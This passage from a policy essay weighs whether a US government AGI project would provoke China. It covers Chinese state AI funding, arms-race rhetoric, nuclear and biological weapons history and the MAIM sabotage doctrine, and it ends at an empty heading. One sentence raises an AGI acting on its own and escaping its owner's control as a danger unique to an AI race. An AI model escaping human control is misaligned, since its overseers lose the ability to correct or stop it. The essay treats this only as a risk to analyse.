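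China's Big Fund raised $47 billion in 2024 to invest in chipmaking equipment and materials. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in AI chip sales in China, but China still makes only a fraction as many AI chips as the United States, and its chips are at least two generations behind. DeepSeek is working with Huawei on programming tools for those chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). If Beijing decided which developers got Huawei's chips, it would have far more influence over training than a 5% shareholder would.

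China requires developers to test models before release and to label AI-generated content, as Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Its regulators blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus. Since April 2026, strategic AI companies have reportedly needed approval to accept American investment, according to JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026).

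### Whether state involvement has calmed Chinese competition

There is little sign that state investment has reduced competition between Chinese AI developers, whose number grew as that investment increased. Investors with links to the government took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited by JawaPos. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state money has reshaped technology funding.

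Leia Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Beijing has launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to young companies, faster than the industry can absorb the money. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. Many investors see a bubble, but Wang thinks it more likely that the policy is working as it did for solar panels and electric cars, where the state also financed new companies.

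Local governments probably add to the crowding among Chinese AI developers. Jason Jia-Xi Wu (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, finds that they have played a pivotal part in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy. A city that wants its own successful developer has little reason to shut down a local one just because another city has a better one.

The leading companies also put each other under heavy pressure. When DeepSeek released its cheap V4.1 Flash model in September 2026, shares in its rivals MiniMax and Z.ai fell. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that people now talk of a "DeepSeek death zone", the position of any developer whose models are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek's. Even the state-run Global Times refers to a "continuing race among Chinese AI firms" in *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in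 new funding round*.

China's experience is decent evidence that state funds and minority stakes don't stop companies from racing each other, but much weaker evidence about a national project, because Beijing hasn't merged its leading developers. A price war doesn't prove that the companies are careless, since a cheap model can be well tested. Nobody knows how fiercely these companies would have competed without the state.

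### Would an American project provoke Beijing?

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, came away from a two-week trip to China thinking that its developers were highly competent but that the country lacked the funding and the will for an AGI push. When he asked people there what might prompt Beijing to make one, most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile project led by the American state would do so fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that a Manhattan Project for AGI might defeat its own purpose, and that Americans who want to keep their lead might do better to stay quiet.

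This is weak evidence, because a few people were guessing how leaders they may never have met would respond to something that hasn't happened. Some may also have wanted to discourage an American project. American hawks distrust this kind of exchange. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, for example, criticises Senator Sanders for hosting two Chinese AI experts on Capitol Hill.

As a rough illustration, suppose someone in Todd's position would hear this suggestion 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Hearing it should then raise a person's confidence in it from 50% to 60%. Hearing it again from people who read the same newspapers should add very little.

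China's past behaviour is better evidence of how it would respond. The share of Chinese venture capital deals (by value) that involved foreign investors fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, which Wang attributes to rising tension with the United States. The state has since intervened. Beijing's rule requiring approval for American investment followed similar American restrictions on investment in China. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* suggests, based on conversations with Chinese experts, that Chinese progress has again followed American restrictions. Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, thinks American pressure is fuelling the funding boom.

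But these were responses to measures that took something away from China, such as chips or investors. An American project would take nothing away at first, and Chinese leaders would have to decide how much it threatened them. So far they have also responded mostly by pursuing self-sufficiency, which is slower and less dangerous than a sprint to AGI.

In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) argues that talk of a race obscures China's own reasons for pursuing AI, including science's role in rescuing the country from foreign aggression. Given that history, China's government might have little interest in beating America to AGI for its own sake, but it might react strongly to an American project that promised dominance.

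American companies could provoke China without any government project. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act if it believed American companies were close to AGI. If so, a government project would mainly make China react sooner.

If Beijing did copy an American merger, it might gain more time than the Americans had. At the growth rate used earlier, pooling the chips of three equal companies gains just under six months, and pooling those of six equal Chinese developers would gain about nine. The figure of six developers is invented, and mixing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's would reduce the gain. Still, a country whose scarce chips are spread among many companies has more to gain from a merger, so a Chinese copy could cancel the lead that an American project was supposed to create.

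### How Americans came to believe in a race

American companies have stood to gain from warning about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* previews research by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell on how the industry used the idea of an AI race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese companies. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

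The argument about China seems to persuade politicians. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that by May 2025 senators from both parties were talking about beating China. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker recalls that even rural broadband policy ended up with "a China element".

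Companies promoted the idea, but "sold" overstates their role if it means they invented it. Transformer itself traces American fears to China's 2017 plan, and some of the people it describes had no obvious commercial motive. The officials who drew up the Biden administration's chip controls had come from universities, research centres and a national commission, and several worried about AGI. A literature review by He and Heeks finds that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the idea of an "AI cold war", although critics of the idea say it also serves technology companies and defence contractors.

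The claim that industry was mainly responsible for the arms-race story has fewer independent sources than it seems to. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States built almost all of the story. Hashim, who edits Transformer, is also the AI journalist whom Responsible Statecraft interviewed about lobbyists' use of the China argument. AI Now Institute similarly argues that companies resisting regulation have been the main users of the arms-race argument since the mid-2010s.

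China could be racing even if every American who said so wanted a contract. People who promote the race also don't always want a government project. Two months after his advertisement, Alexandr Wang co-wrote a paper with Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks that opposed such a project because China might retaliate, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

A false belief in a race could still do a lot of harm. In Armstrong's two-team example, the leader cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.5 only because it expects the follower to undercut it. If the follower isn't trying to win, the leader needlessly accepts an even chance of disaster. Partly for this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse argues that any government project should spend heavily on intelligence about Chinese AI. She says Western observers have tended to overestimate China's AI capabilities. For example,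 many Americans called DeepSeek's R1 model a "Sputnik moment", although later analysis suggested that simple extrapolation could have predicted its performance.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Chinese officials have noticed American policy. Ambassador Zhang Jun complained at the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was pursuing technological hegemony.

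### The view that Beijing is already committed

If China is already racing in secret, an American project would provoke very little response. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute described China's AI efforts as "centralized and regimented", in contrast with an American industry spread across more than 67,000 companies. That description looks wrong now, because China's AI industry lost 80,000 companies in two years, which means it isn't very centralised.

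The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) makes a more careful case that China has learned to invest in talent and steady research funding. China may well be doing this, but such funding can support many goals besides AGI.

The best evidence for this side is in CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, which reports that the city is testing an approach to AGI that Beijing scientists proposed in 2021, in which agents learn by interacting with the real world as well as from large models. A state research institute and Huawei are involved, and there are plans to extend the work nationwide. American analysts who tracked only chatbots and large training runs could miss a serious Chinese effort of this kind. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* says that Western companies have invested so heavily in language models that they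 might struggle to switch if another approach worked better.

The Wuhan project isn't secret, though. Few people outside China had noticed it, which is easier to fix than secrecy. A hidden project to train the largest models would need chips, power and well-known researchers, and their absence elsewhere would be a sign of it. If hawks treat the lack of such signs as proof of good concealment, no evidence could change their minds.

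Chinese leaders could also become more committed to AGI even if the American government doesn't start a project. *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too* describes sessions on self-improving AI at a Beijing conference. If officials hear enough about self-improving AI from their own scientists, they may decide that AGI is worth a national effort, but they might just as well decide that it is too dangerous to rush.

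### Telling a reaction from a sprint

Timing is the main difference between a China that reacts to an American project and one that is racing regardless. The table entries are judgements about what each case would probably look like.

| Sign | China reacts | China races regardless | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State money for frontier training | Jumps after an American project begins | Keeps rising whatever Washington does | Rising at DeepSeek, without an American project |
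| Scarce chips | Move to a few large training sites afterwards | Go to those sites already | Policy still encourages use across the country |
| Leading developers | Merge afterwards | Merge without an American example | Separate and competing |
| Publication | Stops afterwards | Stops as models approach AGI | DeepSeek still develops open models |
| Official targets | Change from adoption to AGI | Already include AGI, perhaps secretly | Public targets are mostly for adoption |

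Only the first row gives much support to the hawks, and it has other explanations. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia and needed money for computing. Its second funding round also came after months of public discussion about American government stakes, so China might have increased its investment even if it was only reacting to the United States. Mergers or a sudden shift of chips away from factories and hospitals would be much stronger evidence of a sprint.

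An American slowdown would also test whether China is racing for its own reasons. If the US government made its developers wait and the Chinese government kept putting more money and chips into frontier training, that would suggest that China is. The behaviour of Chinese companies would be weaker evidence, because they would want to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in any case.

Secrecy would make China's response harder to interpret. If Chinese spies discovered a secret American project and Beijing responded, outsiders would see China speeding up for no apparent reason and might conclude that it had been racing all along. American officials would therefore need a good record of Chinese spending, chip use and research from before the project began. Without one, they could not tell later whether the project had caused China to speed up or whether China had already started to do so without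 their noticing.

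## What the atomic bomb and later state programmes show

As far as outsiders know, no government has run an AGI project, so supporters and critics of state control both look to earlier weapons programmes for evidence. Three questions matter for the race: whether state control provoked the rival, whether it made the work more careful, and whether the work stopped once the reason for haste was gone. There are few cases, and the famous ones tend to be the ones where something went wrong.

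### The Manhattan Project

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because scientists and officials feared that Germany would build one first. But according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never set up an industrial programme. The Americans kept racing against Germany for nearly two years after that decision.

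The Alsos Mission was a team of Allied scientists and intelligence officers who followed the armies across Europe and searched German laboratories. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found what its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The United States continued work on the bomb and first tested one eight months later.

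The United States was still at war with Japan, so its leaders had a reason to continue. But they had hurried because of Germany, and at least one of them already had the Soviet Union in mind. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the project, recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which its director, General Leslie Groves, said that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing about 40 years later and didn't claim to remember Groves's exact words.

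Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. When Rotblat asked why others stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

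His departure couldn't persuade anyone else, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Similar rules at an AGI project would stop researchers who resign from explaining why, and outsiders would lose one of the few warnings they now get.

The Manhattan Project did not provoke Germany, because the Germans barely knew about it. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) examines conversations among captured German physicists. Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker could recall only hints of Allied interest from 1940, before the project had really begun. Werner Heisenberg remembered hearing from the German Foreign Office, about a year before the conversations, that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, but this was a reported threat rather than specific intelligence about the project.

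The Manhattan Project's record on safety is mixed. Before the first test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. But two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents in which they were moving material around a plutonium core by hand. Both accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender, Slotin's nine months after, so wartime haste can't be the whole explanation.

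### How the Soviet Union found out

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from some foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

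Flyorov's letter was probably not what first alerted the Kremlin. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Still, Flyorov, a junior officer, had worked out from a few magazines what the Allies were spending enormous sums to hide. If well-known AI researchers joined a government project and stopped publishing, Chinese scientists could draw the same conclusion.

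The Soviets got another clue from American secrecy after the war. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how, for the second edition, Groves removed a reference to an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors. Soviet officials compared the two editions and found what he had wanted to hide.

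The Soviet response began as a small programme that Stalin approved in late 1942 or early 1943, according to the Wilson Center, which publishes declassified Soviet documents. In September 1944 the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support. Stalin ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, the month the United States bombed Hiroshima.

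The Soviet Union responded modestly when it learned of the secret American bomb project, and on a huge scale once it saw the project succeed. The war explains part of the difference, since the Soviet Union had few resources to spare before 1945. If China responded in the same way, it might begin to sprint only when an American AGI project succeeded, just as the Americans were hoping to slow down and use their lead to work on safety.

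The effect of state control is harder to judge. Private companies did much of the work on the American bomb; DuPont, for example, built the Hanford reactors. Stalin would surely have wanted a bomb even if a private company had owned the American one.

The first Soviet test came in August 1949, about four years after the American one. Spies had supplied such detailed plans that the device was an exact copy of the Nagasaki bomb, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Two American government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Groves was still comparing the Soviet Union to an oxcart in 1948, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would last until 1956. The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. Zaidi and Dafoe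 date the Soviet equivalent to 1955.

State control did not make the Soviet programme careful. From 1949, the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which people downstream used for drinking and washing. A private company might have done the same, but villagers could have sued it or complained to the government. At Mayak, the government was the polluter, and it kept the site secret.

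### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer was based on a report by a State Department committee whose main technical expert was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He and his colleagues thought inspections alone would not stop cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

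President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only after the system of control was working.

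This order of steps was a serious problem for Moscow. One of the first was a survey of uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources while the Americans kept their bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviets would have to show their only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Inspectors might also have found targets for an American attack, and the Soviets expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority.

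Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted to consider ways of enforcing the ban only after it was in place. The United States refused because it was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack in Europe. In December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

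Declassified cables show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway warns against reading this as a sign that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin was already building a bomb and wanted to stop the Americans from gaining politically from theirs. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail, so better diplomacy would probably not have succeeded.

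The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China a deal once America is clearly winning. It suggests that a rival that expects to catch up will refuse. If Moscow valued having its own bomb at 10, shared control at 4 and permanent inferiority at 0, it would refuse any deal if it thought its chance of catching up was above 40%. Stalin had spies inside the Manhattan Project and a large army in Europe, so he could reasonably think his chances were much better than that.

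Aschenbrenner assumes that China would know it had lost the race, whereas Stalin did not believe in 1946 that the Soviet Union had lost. If Aschenbrenner is right, the offer might do better than Baruch's. But if the American lead were long enough to convince Chinese leaders that they could never catch up, they would also have no way to enforce American promises.

In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb and start talks before anyone had it. Stalin already knew about it from his spies, so telling him would have given away less than the two leaders thought. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control, but they think equal military power might have made a fair bargain easier to find. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in Moscow in 1972, when both had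 large arsenals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study issued around that time, presents the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks. Bohr's proposal and the 1972 agreements give some support to negotiating while neither side has a decisive lead, though much else had changed by 1972, including the leaders.

### A race inside one government

Hadshar and Davidson's point that teams inside a single project could race each other has a precedent. In September 1952, the American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The physicist Edward Teller had complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet test of 1949 had strengthened his case. A committee of government science advisers under Oppenheimer saw no need for a rival laboratory.

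Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen device on 1 November, two months after Livermore opened. That removed Teller's main argument for a new laboratory, but Livermore stayed open and still designs weapons today. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. It then competed with Los Alamos for decades to design new warheads, and won early prestige with one small enough for the Polaris submarine missile.

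Neither laboratory could use its weapons without the government's permission, which made this rivalry less dangerous than one between companies. The rivalry also gave the United States a second group of experts who understood warheads well enough to find faults in the first group's designs, and the laboratories now review each other's work. A government could set up two AGI teams for the same reason, but it would need to reward them for finding faults as well as for being first.

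### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". In a 1958 estimate, since declassified, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

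Satellite photographs soon disproved the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, had given some of the highest estimates. President Eisenhower had doubted the Soviet lead, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights. He could not publish them without admitting to the flights, so voters did not see the government's evidence against the race.

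Kennedy's administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force rapidly in the 1960s, probably in part because of the American build-up, and a race that had begun with a mistake became real.

This case supports the view that Americans exaggerate China's drive for AGI. But the same government had badly underestimated Soviet progress towards the bomb ten years earlier. American officials might be wrong about China in either direction, and a project that kept its intelligence secret would make it harder for anyone else to correct them.

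### A hidden programme under a treaty

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. In 1972 both countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker and employed tens of thousands of people.

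In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

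This is the best historical evidence for those who distrust an agreement with China, because the United States stopped and its rival sped up. Some Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have disproved this, but the convention did not provide for routine ones. The American decision was also easier than giving up AGI would be. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little security when the Soviets cheated. A country that stopped working on AGI might have no comparable protection.

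State control also made the accident worse. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat patients without being told the cause, and the government that had caused the leak controlled the investigation.

### Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the agency Baruch had proposed. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes how it brought in "partial measures" against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported, most countries promised not to build the bomb and agreed to let the agency check. Its inspectors measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved them.

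In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Inspections don't fully explain the smaller number, because alliances, cost and public opinion also discouraged countries from building the weapons. Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

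South Africa is a more encouraging example. It secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left nearby Angola. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors checked its account of the programme. President F. W. de Klerk could order the dismantling because the state controlled the whole programme.

The treaty did not stop the race between the two leading nuclear states, which kept expanding their arsenals for years. Similar inspections for AGI might discourage new competitors more than they restrain the United States and China.

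The table compares the cases. The entries are judgements, and historians dispute several of them.

| State programme | Did it provoke a rival? | Was the work careful? | Did it stop when the reason had gone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | Not Germany; the Soviet Union, mainly after Hiroshima | Partly | No |
| Soviet bomb | Yes, it hastened the American hydrogen bomb | No | The reason remained |
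| Livermore | Its separate effect is unclear | Partly | No |
| American missile build-up | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Soviet biological weapons | Little, because they were secret | No | Not for two decades |
| South African bomb | Little sign of it | Unclear | Yes |

The last column is the most worrying for supporters of an AGI project, but it probably makes governments look worse than they are, because programmes that end early seldom become famous. Sweden, for instance, gave up its work on a bomb in the 1960s. De Klerk and Nixon had both recently taken office when they ended programmes that earlier leaders had built up, so an AGI project might be easier to stop after an election than after a worrying test.

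### How AI differs from the bomb

Atomic bombs had no commercial market in 1945, and the value of nuclear power was uncertain. AI already earns companies billions of dollars, so a government that restricted it would give up economic growth as well as military power. Baruch could propose that an authority own the dangerous plants and leave harmless research to others. That division would be harder to make for AI, because the same model might write a company's software and attack a foreign network.

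Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that states funded and controlled early nuclear work, while companies do most AI research and share much of it widely. An American project would take over an industry that Chinese developers have studied for years. It might therefore be less of a revelation than the Manhattan Project was, but its lead would be harder to keep. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Test scores can converge because both systems are near the maximum, so these figures may overstate how quickly China caught up. Even so, few people now expect an American lead to last four years, as it did with the bomb.

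AI development is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. The Soviet test in 1949 surprised American officials, but their aircraft picked up its radioactive debris within days. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is being trained inside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that civilian and military AI often function identically, so checking an agreement would expose a state's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring it to run on different hardware. This could help with limits on weapons, but a dangerous AGI might come from a civilian laboratory.

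Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more warheads add little to its security, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits on their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to a state's power, so rival states might never feel they had enough.

Finally, an AGI, unlike a bomb, might act on its own and escape its owner's control. Rendall and colleagues call this the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. It could make an agreement easier than it was in 1946, when Stalin had no reason to think that an American bomb would escape American control and threaten both countries. But the leaders of 1946 failed to agree even though they had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Today's leaders would have to act on a danger that they have never seen and that some consider science fiction.

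## How distrust between states could turn a race into conflict

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to share control of the atomic bomb, but neither attacked the other's bomb programme. Leaders in an AI race might be more willing to attack a rival's programme if they believed the first state with AGI could soon disarm all the others.

Conflict could begin with a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if neither government wanted to dominate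 the other, Chinese officials could see the same lead as a threat, and their efforts to close it would seem to confirm Bessent's view.

### From a race to an attack

A preventive attack uses sabotage or force to stop a rival state from gaining a capability. Suppose Chinese spies report that an American project is close to AGI. Chinese leaders would have little reason to attack if they expected AGI only to make Americans richer. They would have much more reason if they expected it to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, for example by locating every Chinese missile submarine.

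Chinese leaders would want to know how close an American project was to building AGI. They couldn't learn this from satellites, and a spy's report might be weeks out of date. The American president could promise not to use AGI against China, but a later president might ignore the promise. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states can go to war for reasons like these. Each state knows things about its own strength that the other can't check, and neither can guarantee that it will treat the other well once the balance of power has shifted.

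Chinese leaders might also decide they could not wait for better intelligence if they thought they could stop the project this year but not next year. They might start with sabotage that they could deny, and turn to open force if that failed.

Both sides could also misjudge their chances in the fighting that followed. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks.

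### When an attack looks worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the rival will gain dominance if nobody stops it, and L the loss if it does. Let q be the probability that an attack would prevent this, and C the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. A state that does nothing can expect to lose pL. A state that attacks pays C, and the attack may still fail, so it can expect to lose C + (1 − q)pL. Attacking therefore looks worthwhile when

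q × p × L > C.

Suppose q is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 10. If leaders put p at 0.1, pqL is 5 and an attack isn't worth its cost. If a new intelligence report persuades them that p is 0.3, pqL rises to 15 and an attack becomes worth its cost, even though the rival's project may not have changed. These figures are illustrative, and nobody could measure the real ones.

A cost of 10 could represent a 5% chance of a war twice as bad as the rival's dominance. If leaders put the chance of such a war at 10%, the cost would be 20, and even a p of 0.3 would not justify attacking.

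The calculation also assumes that leaders must decide now. Suppose they chose 0.3 because they think p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Suppose they also expect to learn which value is right within a year, before the rival could gain dominance. Attacking now gains them 5 on average. If an attack would work just as well next year, they can wait and attack only if p turns out to be 0.5. Waiting would gain them 15 half the time, or 7.5 on average, so they should wait.

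But if the rival is moving its computers underground and q will fall to 0.2, an attack next year would gain them nothing even if p were 0.5, so waiting is worth 0 and they should attack now. A state that starts to protect its data centres could therefore provoke the attack it fears, unless it can finish before anyone notices.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for managing this danger relies on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper in which they also opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. They think supporters of such a project wrongly assume that China would accept lasting inferiority. They also expect China to notice the project, since the data centres would be too large to hide.

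In their view, rivals would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the United States could dominate them, and if Americans lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. The p in the inequality would then have to include the chance of either disaster.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their doctrine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

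A state might respond by spying on a project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs. If those failed, it might attack openly and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that fear of the stronger measures would discourage states from making the bid. To stop sabotage from growing into a war, they suggest that states make clear in advance what would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough transparency to prevent false alarms.

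The doctrine also applies to private projects. Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Meta's data centres would be targets if a rival state thought the company was close to superintelligence.

### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Under MAIM, a state would have to act on uncertain signs before the superintelligence existed, whereas retaliation under mutual assured destruction follows an event that nobody could miss. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the doctrine's proponents admit. Progress from a better algorithm, for example, might leave no visible sign.

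Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5% of years, and an intelligence agency detects 80% of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about 30% of its alarms would be real. In the earlier illustration, a p of 0.3 justified an attack, so a state could follow the doctrine and still find that about seven in ten of its attacks hit harmless projects. American officials might be especially likely to make this mistake, since Chinese policy has so far focused more on spreading AI than on reaching AGI first.

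The threshold for a response is also unclear. Companies already use AI to help build better AI, so a state can't treat every such use as a bid for dominance. It would have to decide how much to tolerate, and its rival would have to know the limit. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, thinks MAIM would need clearer limits than the original proposal sets.

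If AI went from matching people to far surpassing them in a few weeks, a government that began with spying and warnings might run out of time to stop a rival, so it would be tempted to go straight to force. If the same progress took years, no single advance would seem worth a war, and the rival could reach the same level in small steps. Sabotage might also only delay a project, because its researchers would still know how to train the model and would probably restart in better-hidden places.

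Supporters of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. A government that wasn't sure how its rival would interpret a huge training run might not start one. The cost of mild sabotage is also low enough to justify trying it on weak evidence. If L is 100, a cyberattack with a cost of 1 and a 10% chance of working is worthwhile when p is above 0.1.

If two states both thought sabotage was easy, they might attack each other's AGI projects constantly, and each attack could do more damage than planned or lead to retaliation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a warning to supporters of an AGI Manhattan Project than as a way to keep a race stable.

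### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

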